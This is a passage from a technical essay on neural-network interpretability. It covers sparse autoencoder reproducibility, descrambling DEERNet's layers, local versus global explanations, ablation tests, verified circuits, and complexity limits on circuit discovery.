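Sparse autoencoders describe a layer's signals with more directions than the layer has neurons. They add another source of disagreement because they must themselves be trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same signals in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the latents across each pair as closely as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

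In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared across training runs, compared with 30% of about 131,000 in the larger Llama 3 8B. When nine autoencoders were compared for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were interpretable, so a convincing description of a latent doesn't mean that another run would find it.

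Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the latents were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents. This helps explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports results robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with high overlap used smaller autoencoders without TopK. They conclude that the latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the signals, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

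Smoothness descrambling has an advantage over an autoencoder, whose training can end in many different local minima. For a given network and data set, an eigensolver finds an exact minimiser without random starting weights, and the remaining freedom in choosing the minimiser is known precisely.

But some of the variation among autoencoders resembles near ties in principal component analysis. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents had much less effect on the model's predictions. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same space.

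To see how this could happen, the researchers created artificial signals from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a direction found in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. A shared plane is therefore enough to cause this kind of instability, though some unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

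Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, though automatic scoring still rated many of the descriptions highly. Agreement between runs therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one more clearly than the description scores did.

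## Whether a readable layer explains a decision

A correct and stable description of a layer may not answer a user's question. A chemist who gets a peak at 4 nanometres from DEERNet may want to know how its first layer transforms signals in general, or why this signal produced that peak. Researchers call an explanation of a model's overall behaviour global and an explanation of one output local. A descrambled matrix is global because it is the same for every input, but it covers only one layer.

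*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) precisely defines the difference between local and global explanations for models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A set of input features is a local sufficient reason for a decision if fixing those features at their current values guarantees that decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is a global sufficient reason if, for every input, fixing those features at that input's values guarantees the model's decision on it.

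Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant owns a house, or has both a job and a guarantor. For someone who has only a house, owning it is a sufficient reason. For someone without a house, the job and the guarantor together are sufficient. The only global sufficient reason contains all three features, because each of them makes a difference for some applicant. It describes the model correctly but doesn't explain why either applicant's loan was approved.

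Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, while a single decision can have exponentially many minimal local ones. When an applicant meets all three conditions, the decision has two minimal local reasons: the house alone, and the job together with the guarantor.

### What a descrambled matrix contributes to each question

If we multiply DEERNet's descrambled first matrix by a particular signal, we learn how much of each hidden wave that signal produces. This information is specific to that signal, but it covers only the steps before the activation function, which mixes the waves.

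Before the final log-sigmoid function, the second matrix gives the output at each distance as a weighted sum of hidden signals. Descrambling the hidden side of the matrix doesn't change this sum, so we could list how much each descrambled signal contributes to a peak.

However, the list of contributions depends on the rotation. Suppose two hidden neurons output 0.6 and 0.2, and both have a weight of 1. They contribute 0.6 and 0.2 to a sum of 0.8. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the signals are about 0.57 and −0.28 and the weights are about 1.41 and 0, so the first signal contributes the entire 0.8. The smoothness criterion determines the rotation without reference to the decision, so it gives us no reason to prefer the second list to the first.

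### Exact linear maps for single inputs

A different method works from a single input. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), a perspective piece by developers of the method, describes networks that use ReLU and have no biases. For a given input, each ReLU either passes on its signal or blocks it, so the network acts as one matrix. The matrix contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and multiplying it by the input reproduces the output exactly.

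In the three-neuron network from the beginning, for example, the input (2, 1) activates neurons A and B but not C. Adding up the paths through A and B gives a matrix with rows (−1, 5) and (4, 1). The first output is therefore 2·(−1) + 1·5 = 3, where the first input contributes −2 and the second contributes 5. The input (1, 2) activates all three neurons, which changes the first row to (−4, 8).

(Biases don't prevent an exact account. They add a constant that belongs to none of the inputs, so part of the output remains unassigned.)

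Arcadia Science reports using the method to find which genes a network relied on when it placed cells on a two-dimensional map of cell types. It also reports a test on simulated genetic data, where averaging the matrices over many inputs recovered the true effects of single genes, and a more elaborate average recovered interactions between pairs of genes.

DEERNet's tanh function doesn't simply pass or block signals, but we can still write tanh(z) as a multiple of z. At z = 2, for example, the multiplier is 0.482. If C is the diagonal matrix of these multipliers for a given signal x, the sums that enter the log-sigmoid function are exactly

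W₂ C W₁ x

The rows of W₂CW₁ are in order of distance and its columns are in order of time, so we can read this matrix without descrambling. Scrambled hidden neurons make a layer hard to understand, but we can still find which parts of a signal contributed to a peak.

With tanh, the map accounts for the output but doesn't predict how it would change if the signal changed. At z = 2, the multiplier is 0.482, but the slope of tanh is 0.071. With ReLU, the map predicts the effect of small changes, but it omits the conditions that switched each neuron on or off. In the example, C is active only when the second input exceeds the first, and neither matrix contains that comparison. Arcadia Science describes the method as replacing one nonlinear network with a large collection of linear models, which someone must then interpret.

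### The replica of DEERNet

Amey and colleagues offered a replica of the two-layer DEERNet as confirmation of their interpretation. They built it from standard parts of signal processing:

- a notch filter of order 256, which removes the background;
- a low-pass filter of order 32, which removes noise;
- a matrix M, which turns the filtered signal into a distance distribution.

A filter's order is the number of earlier samples it combines with the current one. The researchers chose the frequency bands of both filters to roughly match the patterns they had seen in the Fourier transform of the descrambled first matrix.

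They calculated M from simulated examples. Let A contain signals computed from the integral equation and B the distance distributions that produced them. M is then the matrix that minimises

‖MA − B‖² + λ‖M‖²

which gives M = BAᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹, a regularised pseudoinverse. The first term rewards correct answers and the second penalises large weights, which would amplify noise. In the earlier example with two possible distances, exact inversion amplified noise along the weak direction about 200 times. With λ = 0.01, that factor falls to about 0.5.

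Amey and colleagues show the replica's output for one simulated signal. After filtering, the signal matched the correct one apart from noise, and the distance distribution was in "reasonable agreement" with the known answer. They describe the replica's performance as similar to the neural networks'. They also inspected a large database of inputs and found that the filter bands occasionally needed adjusting to match the network, always for physical reasons they could explain.

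The comparison is informal. Neither version of the paper gives error statistics for the replica. The network output shown for comparison comes from a different signal, measured on a protein sample, so the two examples don't show how the network and the replica differ on the same input.

More importantly, M did not come from DEERNet. Anyone who knows the integral equation could calculate it without training a network, and it would be the same if DEERNet worked differently. The researchers also included the frequency rescaling in M instead of building it separately. The replica's success therefore doesn't test the cube-root curve, the frequency-division multiplexing or the Chebyshev polynomials. It tests only the two filters, and is evidence only that a sensible method of analysing DEER signals can use them.

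As described, the replica also has no counterpart to the tanh or log-sigmoid function. It is linear, so doubling the signal doubles the answer. It doesn't test the proposed conversion of polynomials into peaks.

The adjustments to the filter bands are evidence that the replica differs from DEERNet. DEERNet processes every signal with the same weights, so if the replica needs new settings for some signals, its fixed filters don't fully describe what the network does.

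Comparing the two systems' mistakes on the same signals would be more informative. Two good methods will agree on most signals even if they work differently, because each signal has only one correct answer. If the replica also failed on the same signals as DEERNet, and in the same way, that would be much stronger evidence that the two work similarly.

### Removing a component and predicting the result

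Testing how a network works usually involves changing the network. An explanation should predict what happens when we remove one part, and two explanations that make the same predictions about normal behaviour may make different ones about the effect of the removal.

For example, the earlier two-neuron network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Another network could compute it as 2·ReLU(x) − x, using a direct connection from input to output. Both give 3 when x = 3. If we remove the neuron that computes ReLU(x), the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs −3.

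DEERNet's descrambled second matrix suggests that outputs at shorter distances depend on weaker components of the hidden signals. If so, removing those components should damage the peaks at short distances and leave the peaks at long distances mostly intact. Amey and colleagues don't report testing this.

Removing part of a network to test whether it matters can give misleading results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which parts cancel. A simplified version is a network that outputs x₂ + x₁ − x₁. Removing either of the last two terms changes the output, so both seem necessary, but removing them together changes nothing. The result can also depend on what replaces the missing part. Setting a neuron to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers use the neuron's average value instead.

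A test that succeeds on the inputs someone tried may fail on others. Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits in image classifiers by removing neurons or filters, as long as the scores stayed close to those of the full network. They compared the usual method, which checks sampled inputs, with one that requires a proof that the scores stay close for every input in a small region around the samples. The proof treats the network and the circuit as one larger network with a shared input, and bounds the difference between their outputs.

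Depending on the data set, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed close to the full network throughout the region. The verified circuits were all guaranteed to do so and were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the sampled circuits. But each verified search took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second, and current verification software can't handle the largest models.

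### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard for explanations. They think someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input.

In one study, researchers trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to combine two permutations of five objects into one. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. According to the researchers' explanation, the hidden neurons represent a permutation by how it rearranges a small set of vectors.

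A program uses this explanation to build an idealised version of the network. The idealised version is symmetrical in both inputs, so checking one input checks them all. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. If the idealised network puts the correct answer 5 points ahead of any other, and the deviations could reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also be right. The real network's accuracy is guaranteed to be at least the share of inputs for which this argument works.

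For 45% of the networks, the guarantee was at least 95%. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The saving matters because a faster proof has to use some structure in the network, while trying every input requires no understanding of it.

The program could guarantee nothing for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many did not fit the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked part of the expected set of neurons. The researchers would have missed this if they had looked only at the successful networks.

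Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, which other researchers had supported with removal tests. It gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100 networks. They then repeated the removal tests on a network for which they knew the explanation was wrong, and the results again favored it. They conclude that removal tests can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. A high guarantee, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the calculation was too pessimistic.

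A similar check seems feasible for DEERNet. Suppose we replace W₁ with a simplified matrix W̃₁ that contains only the operations we think we understand. The slope of tanh is never more than 1 and that of the log-sigmoid function is never more than ¼, so the output for a signal x can change by at most

¼ g ‖(W₁ − W̃₁)x‖

where g is the largest gain of W₂. If g is 4 and the simplification changes the preactivations by a total length of 0.05, the whole output changes by at most 0.05. A small bound over a realistic range of signals would show that nothing important is missing from W̃₁. The replica provides no such assurance, because nobody has bounded its distance from the network.

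### Classifiers, tables and language models

As far as is known, the practical networks that Amey, Keeley and Sule and their colleagues have descrambled are all for signal processing. Even so, Amey and colleagues had to replace the smoothness criterion for the speech denoiser. Smoothness is even less justified for many other networks.

An image classifier outputs scores for categories such as cat, lorry and ship. Its later hidden layers may contain evidence for and against each category, and there is no reason why evidence for a cat should vary smoothly into evidence for a lorry. But descrambling would produce waves, as it does for any layer.

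The input columns of tabular data, such as age, income, debt and rent, have no natural order, so the frequency of a neuron's weights across them is as arbitrary as a frequency across scrambled hidden neurons.

In a language model, the hidden signals for each word form a list of numbers in which neighbouring positions have no particular relation. Word order is a separate dimension, and smoothing along it would also be questionable, since one word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of the next.

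A different criterion might suit these networks, but researchers don't agree on which. It could favor few active signals, statistical independence, or directions that match concepts people can name, and each choice assumes something different about the network. For classifiers, concept activation vectors already provide directions that match named concepts, so it isn't clear that descrambling would add much there.

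A weak signal can decide a classification when two categories have similar scores. If the scores are 2.1 and 2.0, a contribution of 0.2 can determine which is higher. A description that accounts for 99% of a weight matrix's norm may therefore leave out the signal that decided the classification.

### Limits from complexity theory

Finding the parts of a network responsible for a decision can take an infeasible amount of computation. DEERNet's 80 hidden neurons have about 1.2 × 10²⁴ subsets, far too many to test one by one. This raises the question of whether a cleverer search could always avoid testing them all.

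Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in fully connected networks. One task was to decide whether a circuit below a given size can by itself reproduce the network's output for one input. They proved that this task is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

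Requiring the circuit to work for all inputs puts the task in a class believed to be harder still. Neither limiting the number of layers nor accepting a circuit that is only approximately the smallest removes the difficulty. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also intractable in general. The same three researchers reached a similar conclusion about basic circuit-finding in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024).

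But some less ambitious tasks are easy, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. We can list the neurons in any order and keep only the first k. Keeping none fails and keeping all 80 works, so for some k, adding the next neuron must turn a failing circuit into a working one. Binary search finds such a point in about seven tests. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons, which could explain why practical methods often find working circuits that are larger than necessary.

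Bassan and colleagues proved that, for neural networks, the smallest set of input features that is enough to determine the output is harder to find for one decision than for the whole model. The set for the whole model contains every feature that ever affects the output, so we can check the features one at a time, whereas for a single decision we may have to compare many combinations.

These theorems are about the hardest cases, so a trained network might have a structure that makes it easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, but say their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. They recommend looking for questions that are useful and tractable.

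Smoothness descrambling is tractable because an eigensolver's computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. It avoids the limits on finding the smallest set of neurons responsible for an output because it solves an easier problem, sorting a layer's signals by strength.

### The dispute over rare cases

Some critics think the whole project of reverse-engineering networks is misguided. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of what is in a large model, including the many unusual cases where the risks often are. It adds that if a paragraph could fully describe a model, the model probably wouldn't have needed to be so large.

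DEERNet supports both sides of this argument. Amey and colleagues remark that interpreting the network seems to remove the need for it, since people can apply the same filters and transforms directly. So a short description can sometimes replace much of a small network. But Amey and colleagues had to adjust the filters for occasional signals, which are the kind of exception the commentary refers to.

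Defenders of reverse-engineering can reply that an explanation doesn't have to cover everything if it comes with a statement of where it holds. The work on guarantees provides such statements. Wu and colleagues count the inputs for which their argument fails, and Hadad and colleagues prove that their circuits work for every input in a region, including untested ones. This reply is good for small networks but weaker for large ones, where such proofs are not yet practical and a rare case may lie outside every region anyone has checked.

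The commentary recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits. That may be more practical for large models, but a pattern found by comparing typical examples can miss exceptions too.

Descrambling with the smoothness criterion is particularly likely to miss rare components, because it ranks components by their mean square over the data. A component with a strength of 10 in only one signal out of 10,000 has a mean square of 0.01, so it ranks below a component with a strength of 0.2 in every signal, which has a mean square of 0.04. The rare component therefore lands among the fast waves, where an analyst may dismiss it as noise even if it determines the output whenever it occurs. Descrambling the layer again with a data set full of unusual signals would move it up the ranking, but the analyst would first have to know which signals to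 include.
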